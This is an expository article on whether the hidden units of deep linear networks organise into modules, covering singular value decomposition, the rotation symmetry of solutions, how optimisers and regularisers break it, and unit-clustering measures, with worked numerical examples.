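# Do the hidden units of deep linear networks organise into functional modules?

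## Deep linear networks and what a module of hidden units would be

An artificial neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by adjustable weights and adds up the results. In most networks, the unit then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A deep linear network has hidden units but no nonlinear function. Researchers use such networks as a mathematical model of learning because, under suitable assumptions, they can solve for the whole course of training exactly.

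A module is, roughly, a group of hidden units that handles its own part of a task. Training might produce such groups, or it might leave every unit doing a bit of everything. Researchers give the word several meanings, and whether deep linear networks develop modules depends a good deal on which meaning they use.

### The network and its error

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the hidden activity is h = W1 x, where x is the vector of inputs and W1 is a matrix of weights. W1 has one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. The output is W2 h = W2 W1 x, where W2 is a second weight matrix with one row for each output and one column for each hidden unit. Deeper networks add more matrices to the product.

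Training uses examples that pair an input with a desired output. The squared-error loss is the squared difference between the desired and actual output, summed over the outputs and averaged over the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest.

The running example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Its target map is the diagonal matrix G = diag(3,1), so input 1 should drive output 1 with strength 3, input 2 should drive output 2 with strength 1, and neither input should affect the other output. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of G − W2 W1. A network with all its weights at zero has a loss of 9 + 1 = 10, and one that reproduces only the link of strength 3 has a loss of 1.

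### Why anyone studies a network this limited

W2 W1 is a single matrix, so a network with no hidden units could store G directly. The hidden layer matters because it changes how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the equations of gradient descent for this case. The change in W1 contains W2 as a factor and the change in W2 contains W1, so how fast each layer learns depends on the other layer's weights. The equations contain products of up to three weights, which makes them nonlinear even though the network is linear.

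A chain of two weights shows how a hidden unit changes the course of learning. Let a be the weight into the hidden unit, b the weight out of it, and s the strength the product ab should reach. Then a grows at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If both weights start small, they grow slowly at first, then faster as each increases the other's growth rate, and level off as ab approaches s. Without a hidden unit, a single weight θ changes at the rate s − θ, so it approaches s exponentially.

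The formula of Saxe and colleagues gives the learning times for the running example. Suppose each link has its own chain, with a equal to b, and each product starts at 0.001. In units of the learning time constant, the link of strength 3 reaches half its target at about 1.3, when the link of strength 1 has reached little more than 1 per cent of its target. The weaker link reaches half its target at about 3.5. With no hidden layer and a start from zero, both links reach half their targets at 0.69.

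Ordinary nonlinear networks also show plateaus and sudden drops of this kind, which is much of the reason for studying the linear model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare it to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a solvable case that supplies intuition for systems nobody can solve. The behaviours they say it shares with nonlinear networks include a strong dependence of the final solution on the starting weights, which will matter a great deal for modules. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that researchers should fully work out the consequences of layered structure before turning to the nonlinear functions.

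Saxe and colleagues found that their curves matched a nonlinear network on one task, but warned that the match probably depends on the task. Linear networks also differ from nonlinear ones in a way that both helps and limits the study of modules. A nonlinear function singles out individual hidden units because it acts on each one separately. Linear networks have no such function, so if their units form groups, the cause must be something else, such as the starting weights or a penalty on the size of the weights.

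### Singular modes

To describe what a hidden unit does, we first need to split the target map G into parts. The standard method is the singular value decomposition, G = U S V^T, which writes any matrix as a sum of singular modes. Each mode has an input direction (a column of V), an output direction (a column of U) and a strength, called the singular value (a diagonal entry of S). The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

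The modes of G = diag(3,1) can be read directly from its diagonal. One runs from input 1 to output 1 with strength 3, and the other from input 2 to output 2 with strength 1.

A mode usually involves many inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) illustrate this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants. Its input direction has positive values for the canary and the salmon and negative values for the oak and the rose. Its output direction has a positive value for "can move" and a negative value for "has roots". Finer distinctions, such as bird versus fish, have their own modes with smaller strengths.

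The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the same singular values as the running example, 3 and 1. But its stronger mode responds to the sum of the two inputs and its weaker mode to their difference, so both modes use both inputs and both outputs.

### What one hidden unit contributes

Singular modes are properties of the input-output map and need not correspond to individual hidden units in the network. The product W2 W1 is a sum over hidden units, where each unit contributes its outgoing column of W2 multiplied by its incoming row of W1. The row and column together define the unit's role, since the row determines which inputs excite the unit and the column determines how the unit affects the outputs.

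Here are two networks that both compute diag(3,1) exactly. The last column gives each unit's contribution as a matrix, one output per row.

| Network | Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Contribution to the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private units | 1 | (1.73, 0) | (1.73, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Private units | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Mixed units | 1 | (1.22, 0.71) | (1.22, 0.71) | (1.5, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.5) |
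| Mixed units | 2 | (−1.22, 0.71) | (−1.22, 0.71) | (1.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5) |

In the first network, each hidden unit has its own function. Deleting unit 1 reduces output 1 to zero and leaves output 2 unchanged. In the second network, both units respond to both inputs and drive both outputs. Their cross-terms, 0.87 and −0.87, cancel when the units' contributions are added. Deleting either unit halves each output's response to the correct input and adds some response to the wrong one. The two intact networks produce the same outputs for any input, because the second is the first with its hidden layer rotated by 45 degrees.

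Two hidden units are too few to form groups. With four, two units could each carry half of the strong link, contributing 1.5 apiece, and the other two could each carry half of the weak link. Each pair would then be a unit-level module, because its units share a role that the other pair lacks.

Hidden units can share a role even if that role is not simple. Four hidden units could also consist of two scaled-down copies of mixed unit 1 and two of mixed unit 2. These units fall cleanly into two groups, although each unit responds to both inputs. The same complication arises in neuroscience. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, call a neural population categorical when its cells encode a discrete set of variables, and category-free when they encode a continuum. They looked for clusters in the cells' responses before deciding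 what any cluster might represent. They found clusters in 1,008 neurons from two monkeys choosing between juices, and the variables that best matched the clusters were fairly simple, such as the value of one juice on offer.

### Three meanings of "module"

The oldest approach is to look for modules in the wiring. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) searched trained networks for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Such a group is a structural module. Hidden units in the same layer of a feedforward network have no direct connections to each other, so a structural module must also include the inputs and outputs. The network with private units splits into two unconnected pieces, each with one input, one hidden unit and one output, while the mixed network is a single connected piece.

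However, wiring is an uncertain guide to function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons each and varied the number of connections between the modules. Each module received its own handwritten digit and had to recognise it, and the two had to share roughly one bit about whether the digits were both odd or both even. The modules specialised only weakly even when fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections were present. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no cross-connections remained.

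Other researchers therefore define modules by function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) treats a module as a cluster of units that function alike. This is the unit-level meaning, and it leaves open whether the units are alike in what drives them or in how they affect the output. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a representation is modular only if each neuron depends on at most one of the underlying variables. The four-unit network made of copied mixed units would be modular under the clustering definition but not under this one.

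In the third meaning, a module is a set of directions in hidden activity that serves one function, rather than a set of individual units. This is called a subspace module. The activity of two hidden units is a point in a plane, and a function may have its own direction in that plane without having its own unit. In the mixed network, input 1 moves the hidden activity along (1, −1) and input 2 moves it along (1, 1). Erasing the activity along (1, −1) removes output 1 and leaves output 2 unchanged, while erasing it along (1, 1) does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe such modules as "rotated off the coordinate axes" and argue that researchers who found only mixed neurons were too quick to conclude that a network had no modules.

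The subspace meaning is much easier to satisfy. Any network with two hidden units that learns diag(3,1) exactly has such a pair of directions, though they need not be at right angles, because the hidden layer has to keep the two inputs separate to produce the correct outputs. Training may or may not align the individual units with those directions.

### A modular task is not yet a modular network

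The target diag(3,1) is itself modular, since separate inputs affect separate outputs. Sun and Guyon (2023) note in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that the field has no agreed definition of modularity, but they distinguish the modularity of a task (how the objective breaks up) from that of a model (how the solution breaks up).

In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) studied gene regulation with the same two-matrix product. One matrix describes how external signals act on transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off), and the other describes how transcription factors act on genes. In the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose affects one set of genes and DNA damage affects another, with little crosstalk, so the goal is modular and G is block-diagonal. Each transcription factor need not serve only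 one of these two responses, and Friedlander and colleagues stress that a modular goal can have a non-modular solution.

The converse does hold, so if the wiring of a linear network splits into separate pieces, the map it computes must split the same way. No such network could compute the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), where both inputs affect both outputs. A network that computes this matrix could still have one hidden unit for the sum of the inputs and another for their difference. Those units would have distinct roles, one for each singular mode, without any structural module. In the running example, dividing the task into separate pieces and dividing it into singular modes happen to give the same result. This keeps the arithmetic simple but hides the fact that researchers must choose between the two on harder tasks.

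### What depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, have often examined networks one unit at a time, asking what each unit responds to. This works for private units, but for mixed units it gives a muddled description of a network that is doing something quite simple. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden representations, so inspecting the units may reveal facts about one particular set of weights that have little to do with the task.

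Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the brain. Some single neurons track one recognisable variable, such as an animal's position, while many others respond to mixtures. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that neurons in neither prefrontal nor parietal cortex mix their responses at random. In the human language network, by contrast, Saha and colleagues point to extensive searches that found no reliable separation of grammar from meaning in single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner can resolve.

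The traditional standard of proof is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another region does the reverse. Béna and Goodman caution that studies relying on single lesions can mislead, even when they show a double dissociation. Removing the mixed network's units one at a time would never produce a double dissociation, even though its two functions are perfectly separable.

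## Why the task leaves the hidden units undetermined

The private network and the mixed network belong to an infinite family of networks that compute diag(3,1). Multiplying W1 on the left by an invertible matrix Q, and W2 on the right by Q^-1, turns any exact solution into a member of the same family. The product becomes W2 Q^-1 Q W1, where Q^-1 and Q cancel, so the output is the same for every input. The hidden activity changes from h to Qh, and Q may rotate, stretch or shear it.

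A shear of the private network changes its hidden units without changing its outputs. The shear adds unit 2's incoming weights, (0, 1), to unit 1's, which become (1.73, 1). Unit 2 keeps its own incoming weights, but its outgoing weights change from (0, 1) to (−1.73, 1) to compensate. Unit 1 now responds to both inputs, and unit 2 drives both outputs. Input 2 reaches output 1 through both units, with strengths 1.73 and −1.73, which cancel.

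### How rare modular solutions are

The two-unit network has eight weights, and an exact solution must satisfy four equations, one for each entry of G. The exact solutions therefore form a four-dimensional set, which matches the four entries of Q. A network with private units has only four nonzero weights and two equations to satisfy (one product must equal 3 and the other 1), so these networks form a two-dimensional set. A two-dimensional surface has no volume in a four-dimensional space, so an exact solution drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the solutions has zero probability of having private units. With four hidden units, the set of exact solutions has 12 dimensions, and the set of those with two units reserved for each link has 6.

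Friedlander and colleagues made the same point about their gene-regulation model, using the identity matrix as the goal. Any invertible matrix multiplied by its inverse gives the identity, so any invertible matrix can be one of the two factors, and almost none of them are diagonal. In their simulations, they evolved a population of 500 matrix pairs, mutating entries by adding random numbers and keeping the fittest pairs. The population reached high fitness with factors that were not modular. They also report that simulations of this type typically drift away from a modular solution even when they start from one.

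Only exactly modular solutions have zero volume, and nearly modular ones occupy some. We also can't predict which solutions training will reach by counting those available, because training could in principle favour a rare kind. We therefore need to know how exact solutions differ from one another.

### Four kinds of exact solution

Braun and colleagues worked out all the solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer, provided that the layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Their result covers any training data, including data with two kinds of input direction that the running example lacks. Irrelevant directions vary in the data without affecting the targets, and unobserved directions never occur in the data.

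Solutions can be grouped into four nested or overlapping types. A general linear solution is any pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error. Each of the other three types also minimises a further quantity.

| Solution type | Further quantity minimised | What remains free | Similarities between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | The mixing matrix Q, and weights from irrelevant and unobserved inputs | Free |
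| Least-squares | Squared entries of the product W2 W1 | As above, but unobserved inputs must have no net effect on the output | Free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Squared hidden activity plus squared entries of W2 | A rotation R, and weights from unobserved inputs | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum-weight-norm | Squared entries of W1 and W2 | A rotation R | Fixed by the data |

The least-squares condition constrains the product of the two matrices but constrains the individual matrices very little. Irrelevant inputs can still excite the hidden units as long as the second layer cancels their effect, which requires enough spare hidden dimensions. On the training data, the hidden activity of a least-squares solution is exactly as free as that of a general one. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom in a network with 16 hidden units that had to place 16 items in a hierarchy of categories.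 They found weights that solved the task and produced hidden activity that, plotted as an image, formed the shape of an elephant.

In the running example both input directions vary and both matter, so the first two types are the same. The inputs are also uncorrelated with equal variance, so the last two types are the same if we average the hidden activity over the examples. This leaves two families, a larger one that allows any invertible Q and a smaller one that allows only rotations and reflections.

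### The free rotation R

Braun and colleagues show that every minimum-weight-norm solution has the form

W1 = R √S V^T and W2 = U √S R^T.

U, S and V come from the singular value decomposition of the target map, and √S contains the square roots of the strengths. R has one row per hidden unit and one column per singular mode. Its columns must have length one and be at right angles to each other, but R is otherwise arbitrary.

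The proof starts from the fact that the weights must be balanced at the minimum, meaning that W1 W1^T equals W2^T W2. A single chain with weights a and b shows why. If ab must equal s, a² + b² is smallest when both weights equal √s, where it equals 2s. For whole matrices, balance forces W1 and W2 to have the same singular values and use the same hidden directions. The singular values of each matrix are then the square roots of the mode strengths, and R specifies which hidden directions the modes occupy.

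In this formula, row i of R lists how much of each mode unit i carries. The unit's incoming weights are a blend of the modes' input directions, and its outgoing weights are a blend of their output directions with the same coefficients. So at minimum weight norm, two units with the same incoming weights must also have the same outgoing weights. Unit-level modules, if there are any, are clusters among the rows of R. The data determine U, S and V, but not how those rows cluster.

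For diag(3,1), U and V are the identity matrix, so W1 is R times diag(1.73, 1). Setting R to the identity gives the private network, and setting it to a 45-degree rotation gives the mixed one.

The private and mixed networks have the same sum of squared weights. The private network's squared weights are 3 and 1 in each layer, for a total of 8. The mixed network has four weights with a square of 1.5 and four with a square of 0.5, which also gives 8. No exact solution has a smaller sum, because the minimum is twice the sum of the strengths, or 2 × (3 + 1).

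The sheared network has a squared-weight cost of 12, but a network with private units can have the same cost. If unit 1 has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and unit 2 is unchanged, the total is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. This cost penalises imbalance between the layers, not mixing itself, and a modular network can be as unbalanced as any other.

### Fixed similarities, free units

Neuroscientists often compare networks or brains using representational similarity analysis. They compute how similar the hidden activity is for every pair of inputs, then compare the resulting tables. Braun and colleagues show that all minimum-weight-norm solutions have the same table. If X holds the inputs as columns, the table equals X^T V S V^T X, which does not depend on R.

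We can check this by presenting the two inputs of the running example one at a time. In the private network they produce the hidden activities (1.73, 0) and (0, 1). In the mixed network they produce (1.22, −1.22) and (0.71, 0.71). In both networks the two patterns are at right angles, and their squared lengths are 3 and 1. The sheared network produces (1.73, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. An experimenter recording from the sheared network would therefore see similar hidden activity for two inputs that have nothing in common in the task.

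The incoming weights of the two private units are at right angles. Those of the two mixed units are 120 degrees apart, because each has a squared length of 2 and their dot product is −1. The two networks therefore have the same table of input similarities even though their units are organised differently. A match between two such tables may be good evidence that the networks represent the task in the same geometry, but it is no evidence about whether either network has unit-level modules.

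Braun and colleagues also followed networks as their weights wandered at random among exact solutions. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and the task had 4 training examples. The correlation between two networks' similarity tables stayed constant throughout the walk when both were minimum-norm solutions, but fluctuated unpredictably when one was only a least-squares solution. A linear readout that they fitted to the hidden activity at the start soon failed, even though the network's own output never changed, because the readout depended on particular units keeping their roles.

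### Noise in the inputs and in the weights

Braun and colleagues found analytically that requiring a network to be robust to input noise does not constrain its hidden units any further. Random noise added to the inputs raises the expected error in proportion to the squared entries of W2 W1. This increase depends only on the overall map, so all least-squares solutions are equally robust. They reached a similar conclusion about performance on new data, since the solutions that do best on a second dataset include ones with nearly arbitrary hidden activity.

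Noise added to the weights has a different effect. A disturbance of W2 is multiplied by the hidden activity, and a disturbance of W1 is multiplied by W2 before it reaches the output. With suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in error is proportional to the squared hidden activity plus the squared entries of W2, plus a constant. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so only they are the most robust to this noise.

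In the running example, suppose every weight receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected loss rises from 0 to about 0.16 in both the private and the mixed network, and to about 0.24 in the sheared one. Robustness to weight noise thus rules out the sheared network and fixes the similarities between inputs. It gives no reason to prefer private units to mixed ones, because a rotation changes neither term of the cost. (Noise that scales with each unit's own activity, as in dropout, is another matter, and a later section takes it up.)

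### Why gradient descent does not choose a rotation

Braun and colleagues deliberately leave aside how a network arrives at its solution. A conservation law partly explains this for gradient descent in the limit of small steps. *The geometry of the deep linear network* (Menon, 2024) reviews a theorem by Arora, Cohen and Hazan that the difference W1 W1^T − W2^T W2 stays constant throughout training, because both terms change at the same rate. If the starting weights are small, this difference is close to zero, and a network that learns to fit the task exactly must end up close to a minimum-weight-norm solution. Small starting weights therefore have much of the effect of a weight penalty, but they don't determine which R the network will have.

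Suppose we train two networks on the same data, and the second starts with the first's hidden layer rotated by R, so that its weights are R W1 and W2 R^T instead of W1 and W2. Both networks have the same remaining error in the map, E = G − W2 W1. With uncorrelated inputs, gradient descent changes the first network's W1 in proportion to W2^T E and its W2 in proportion to E W1^T. Substituting the rotated weights gives R W2^T E and E W1^T R^T for the second network, which are the first network's changes with the same rotation applied. The second network is therefore still a rotated copy of the first after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. The two networks have identical learning curves and end with the same map but different hidden units.

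The argument fails for stretches and shears because gradient descent preserves only the orthogonal part of the larger symmetry. If Q is not orthogonal, the two networks start with the same output, but their weight updates do not correspond, so their training paths diverge.

Researchers commonly draw the starting weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance for every weight in a layer. Their probability density then depends only on the sum of squared weights in each layer, which rotating the hidden units does not change. A starting network and its rotated copy are therefore equally likely. Training them produces networks that are also rotated copies of each other, so every rotated version of a final network is equally likely too.

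Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, give the training half of this argument for any differentiable loss that depends only on the overall map. They also show how little besides the rotation is left to chance when the starting weights are extremely small. If one singular mode of the initial gradient is stronger than all the others, the first stretch of learning follows a single fixed path, the path of a network with one hidden unit per layer, turned by a rotation that depends on the random start. They proved that this happens with certainty in networks of up to three weight matrices, and with a probability of at least one half in deeper ones. (The order in which modes appear over time is the subject of a later section.)

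With two hidden units at minimum weight norm, the rotation angle is equally likely to take any value, and the units are private at every multiple of 90 degrees. About one network in nine will therefore land within 5 degrees of private units by chance, so nearly private units in a single network this small may be due to luck. This quickly becomes less likely in wider layers, since a rotation of ten units involves 45 independent angles.

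Suppose a wide layer has 100 hidden units and the task has only two modes, those of diag(3,1). Each unit is then a point in a plane, and its coordinates are its shares of the two modes. A random R scatters these points in a single cloud around the origin, with no gaps to divide them into groups. This cloud is much closer to the continuum that Onken and colleagues call category-free than to a set of modules.

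The conclusion is about an average over random starts and may not hold for a particular start. If both weight matrices begin diagonal and the target is diagonal, gradient descent never creates a cross-connection, because every off-diagonal entry of the gradient is zero. The separate chains used earlier to calculate learning times started this way, so their modules were already in the initial weights and training only preserved them.

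The Gaussian assumption matters as well. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) considers the closely related case of rotating a network's inputs. It finds that gradient descent is equivariant to all rotations when the starting weights are Gaussian, but only to permutations and sign changes when they come from some other symmetric distribution. The same reasoning applies to the hidden layer, so if each weight starts from a uniform distribution, for example, the equality between rotated networks is no longer exact.

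### Several hidden layers

In a deeper linear network, we can rotate the activity of each hidden layer independently and have the next weight matrix undo the rotation. The argument about training carries over, as Jacot and colleagues show, because the gradient of each weight matrix rotates with the layers on either side of it.

Balanced deep networks have a more general version of the form above. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) writes the weight matrix of layer p as W_p = Q_p Λ Q_{p−1}^T, where each Q is orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Λ is the same in every layer. Q_p appears in W_p and its transpose appears in W_{p+1}, so every Q except the first and last cancels when the weight matrices are multiplied.

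With three weight matrices, each must contribute the cube root of each strength, so for diag(3,1) the diagonal of Λ is (1.44, 1). The first hidden layer can have a rotation of zero and the second a rotation of 45 degrees. The first layer then has private units and the second has mixed ones, but the network still computes diag(3,1) exactly. The sum of squared weights is 9.24 whatever the two angles are. So we cannot infer how a layer is organised from private units in the layer before it.

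Each hidden layer adds dimensions that the task leaves undetermined. Menon counts the dimensions of the set of balanced networks when every layer has the same width d. The overall map accounts for d² of them, and each hidden layer adds d(d − 1)/2 for rotations that have no effect on the map. With three hidden layers of width 100, the map accounts for 10,000 dimensions and the rotations for 14,850, so the task leaves more than half of the dimensions undetermined.

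### What keeps the symmetry and what breaks it

Several common additions to plain gradient descent keep the symmetry. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, keeps it because each of those gradients rotates with the network. Training on small random batches keeps it because the rotation argument holds for any set of examples. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) establishes both points for rotations of the data, and the same reasoning applies to the hidden layer.

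Squared-weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, is the most interesting of these additions because it does reduce the freedom of the hidden units. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, point out that any invertible Q leaves the error unchanged, but only an orthogonal Q also leaves the penalty unchanged. They calculated the curvature of the penalised loss at its minimum in a network with one hidden layer. Along the directions that stretch or shear the hidden activity without changing the map, the curvature is twice the penalty strength, so the penalty pulls the network towards balanced weights. Along the rotations of the active units, the curvature is exactly zero. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) makes the same link starting from balanced networks, which it characterises through a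 minimum principle. Weight decay would turn the sheared network into something close to the private network, the mixed network or any of the rotations in between, since the penalty is the same for all of them.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) sorts popular update rules by whether they preserve hidden rotations. The rules that preserve them include gradient descent, momentum, a version of the optimiser Adam that uses one shared step-size scale for all weights, and Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole gradient matrices.

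Singh also tested the prediction experimentally. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention heads affect the computation only through their product, so they have the same symmetry as W1 and W2. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both members of a pair started with the same function, but one had its query and key matrices rotated relative to the other's. Under stochastic gradient descent and the shared-scale version of Adam, they stayed as close together as two networks whose starting weights differed by one part in ten million. Under standard Adam, they diverged at the first step.

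The remaining ingredients act on units or weights one at a time, which breaks the symmetry. They are update rules that scale each weight's step separately (Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor), penalties on the absolute values of weights, dropout, a requirement that hidden activity be nonnegative, missing connections, and nonlinear functions applied to each unit. Any of them can make some rotations more likely than others, but whether those rotations have private units has to be worked out case by case.

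## Finding clusters of units from weights and activations

In a layer of two units, we can read each unit's role from a short table of weights. A layer of a hundred units has 4,950 pairs to compare, so researchers use a score that measures how strongly the units cluster. Such a score is fairly easy to compute, but its value in a layer with no clusters is harder to determine.

### From similarities to a score

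Lange and colleagues first measure how similar each pair of units is, then search for clusters of similar units. For a layer of n units, the similarities form a symmetric n-by-n table S with no negative entries, where S_ij is the similarity of units i and j. They optionally divide each S_ij by the square root of S_ii S_jj, which gives every unit a similarity of 1 with itself. This prevents a few highly active units from dominating the result.

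The second stage uses a score that Newman and Girvan developed for finding communities in networks. It sets the diagonal of S to zero, because a unit's similarity to itself tells us nothing about groups, and divides the other entries by their total. The resulting table A has entries that sum to 1. For any division of the units into clusters, the modularity score is

Q = the sum over clusters c of (I_c − T_c²).

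I_c is the sum of the entries of A that link two units inside cluster c, and T_c is the sum of the entries in the rows of c's units. The first term of Q adds up the similarity inside clusters. The second is the amount we would expect there if similarity were spread at random, in proportion to each unit's total. Putting every unit in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0, so merging all the units does not produce a high Q.

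If four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, then making each pair a cluster puts all the similarity inside clusters. Each cluster has a T_c of 1/2, so Q is 1 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5. With k equal-sized clusters of this kind, Q is 1 − 1/k.

Lange and colleagues define the modularity of a layer as the highest Q that any division can achieve. The best division also determines the number of clusters, so nobody has to choose it in advance. There are too many divisions to try them all. Their search therefore begins by repeatedly splitting the layer in two, using the signs of an eigenvector's entries, and keeps only the splits that raise Q. It then moves randomly chosen units between clusters, sometimes accepting a small drop in Q to escape a poor division.

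In the running example, the two private units have no similarity to each other, so zeroing the diagonal leaves their table A empty, with nothing to cluster. Q can detect groups of units that share a role, but not a single unit that has a role to itself.

### Four ways for units to be similar

Lange and colleagues use four measures of similarity. Two upstream measures compare what drives the units, and two downstream measures compare how the units affect the output. All four become short matrix expressions in a linear network with one hidden layer. In the table, Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the bars mean the absolute value of each entry.

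| Measure | What it compares | Linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance (upstream) | How two units' activities vary together across the data | \|W1 Σ_x W1^T\| |
| Input sensitivity (upstream) | How the units respond to small changes in each input | \|W1 W1^T\| |
| Output sensitivity (downstream) | How small changes in the units alter each output | \|W2^T W2\| |
| Loss Hessian (downstream) | How changes in two units jointly alter the loss | \|W2^T W2\| |

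The first expression is the covariance of W1 x. The next two follow because the derivative of the hidden activity with respect to the input is W1, and the derivative of the output with respect to the hidden activity is W2. These derivatives are the same for every example in a linear network, but in a nonlinear network they vary between examples, and the measures average over the examples.

The loss Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to hidden activity. For squared error it equals 2 W2^T W2, and normalisation removes the factor of 2, so the two downstream measures coincide. After normalisation, input sensitivity is the absolute cosine of the angle between two units' incoming weights, and output sensitivity is the same quantity for their outgoing weights. (With more hidden layers, W1 and W2 stand for the products of all the matrices before and after the layer.)

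Taking absolute values makes sense in a linear network because reversing the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution to the map unchanged. The measures rightly treat two units whose weights differ only in this way as identical.

### When upstream and downstream similarity agree

If the weights are balanced, W1 W1^T equals W2^T W2, so input sensitivity and output sensitivity give the same table. If the inputs are also whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance), Σ_x is a multiple of the identity matrix and normalised covariance gives the same table. All four measures must then find the same clusters. This holds for every minimum-weight-norm solution, whatever its hidden rotation.

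Covariance gives a different result from the other three measures when the inputs have unequal variances. In the mixed network, the two units' incoming weights are (1.22, 0.71) and (−1.22, 0.71), with a normalised similarity of 0.5. If input 2 has three times the variance of input 1, the covariance of the two activities is −1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 0, so the units are uncorrelated even though their weights have not changed.

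Without balance, upstream and downstream clusters can differ completely. For example, a network can compute the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly by using a separate hidden unit for each of the four input-output links. Upstream similarity then groups the units by the input that drives them, while downstream similarity groups them by the output they feed. Both divisions score Q = 0.5, and knowing one gives no information about the other. The network's squared weights sum to at least 12, whereas the minimum for this map is 8, so a squared-weight penalty would push the network away from this arrangement.

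Lange and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in nonlinear networks. They trained more than 300 networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Most had two hidden layers of 64 units, while others had two layers of 256 or five layers of 64. They varied the strength of three treatments, one at a time: a penalty on squared weights, a penalty on absolute weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. At each strength they trained nine of the smallest networks and three of each larger kind. They discarded networks below 80 per cent accuracy and used 100 untrained networks of each shape for comparison.

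The upstream measures produced largely similar clusters, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. A layer can be divided in several very different ways with nearly the same Q, so Lange and colleagues also scored the clusters from one measure on another measure's table, and found the same split between the families. The split also appeared in the wider and deeper networks, though training slightly increased the agreement between the families.

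These networks differ from the balanced linear case in several ways. Digit pixels are strongly correlated, a classification loss has a Hessian that depends on the current output, and with nonlinear units the conservation law behind balance no longer holds for pairs of different units. The experiments do not show which difference matters most.

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty, especially on upstream measures, although the effect was weaker in the wide networks. Lange and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected dropout to spread each function over many units. The number of clusters barely changed as Q rose. They concluded that units within a cluster had become near-copies of one another, which they say has little to do with the common-sense idea of a module.

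Researchers still differ over whether to measure the upstream or the downstream side of a unit. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an upstream criterion, looking for sets of units that activate together on the same groups of inputs. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) uses a downstream one, following modularity through training with masks based on how sensitive the outputs are. The two kinds of criteria agreed poorly on digits, so a module in one study may not count as a module in the other.

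### Clustering by the wiring

Earlier methods worked directly on the weights. Standard community detection looks for groups with many internal connections, but units in the same layer of a feedforward network are not connected to each other. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, therefore grouped units that connect to the same units in both the layer before and the layer after. They counted a connection as present if the size of its weight exceeded a threshold, then fitted a statistical model in which each community has its own probabilities of connecting to each unit in the neighbouring layers.

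They tested the method on data from three independent networks, each with 15 units per layer, merged into one dataset. They trained a single network with 45 units per layer on the merged data, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and the method recovered the three parts. They also added links between randomly chosen communities in the networks that generated the data. The method still found nearly the right communities with up to seven links but failed with eight or more. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) extends this work by relating each community to particular inputs and outputs, and again recovers three independent networks.

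Thresholding discards the signs and relative sizes of the weights, which are needed to distinguish the units in the mixed network. Both mixed units have four sizeable weights, so a low threshold leaves them with identical connections, and the method would put them in one community. The success on merged data shows that the method can find separate wiring where it exists, but not how often training produces it.

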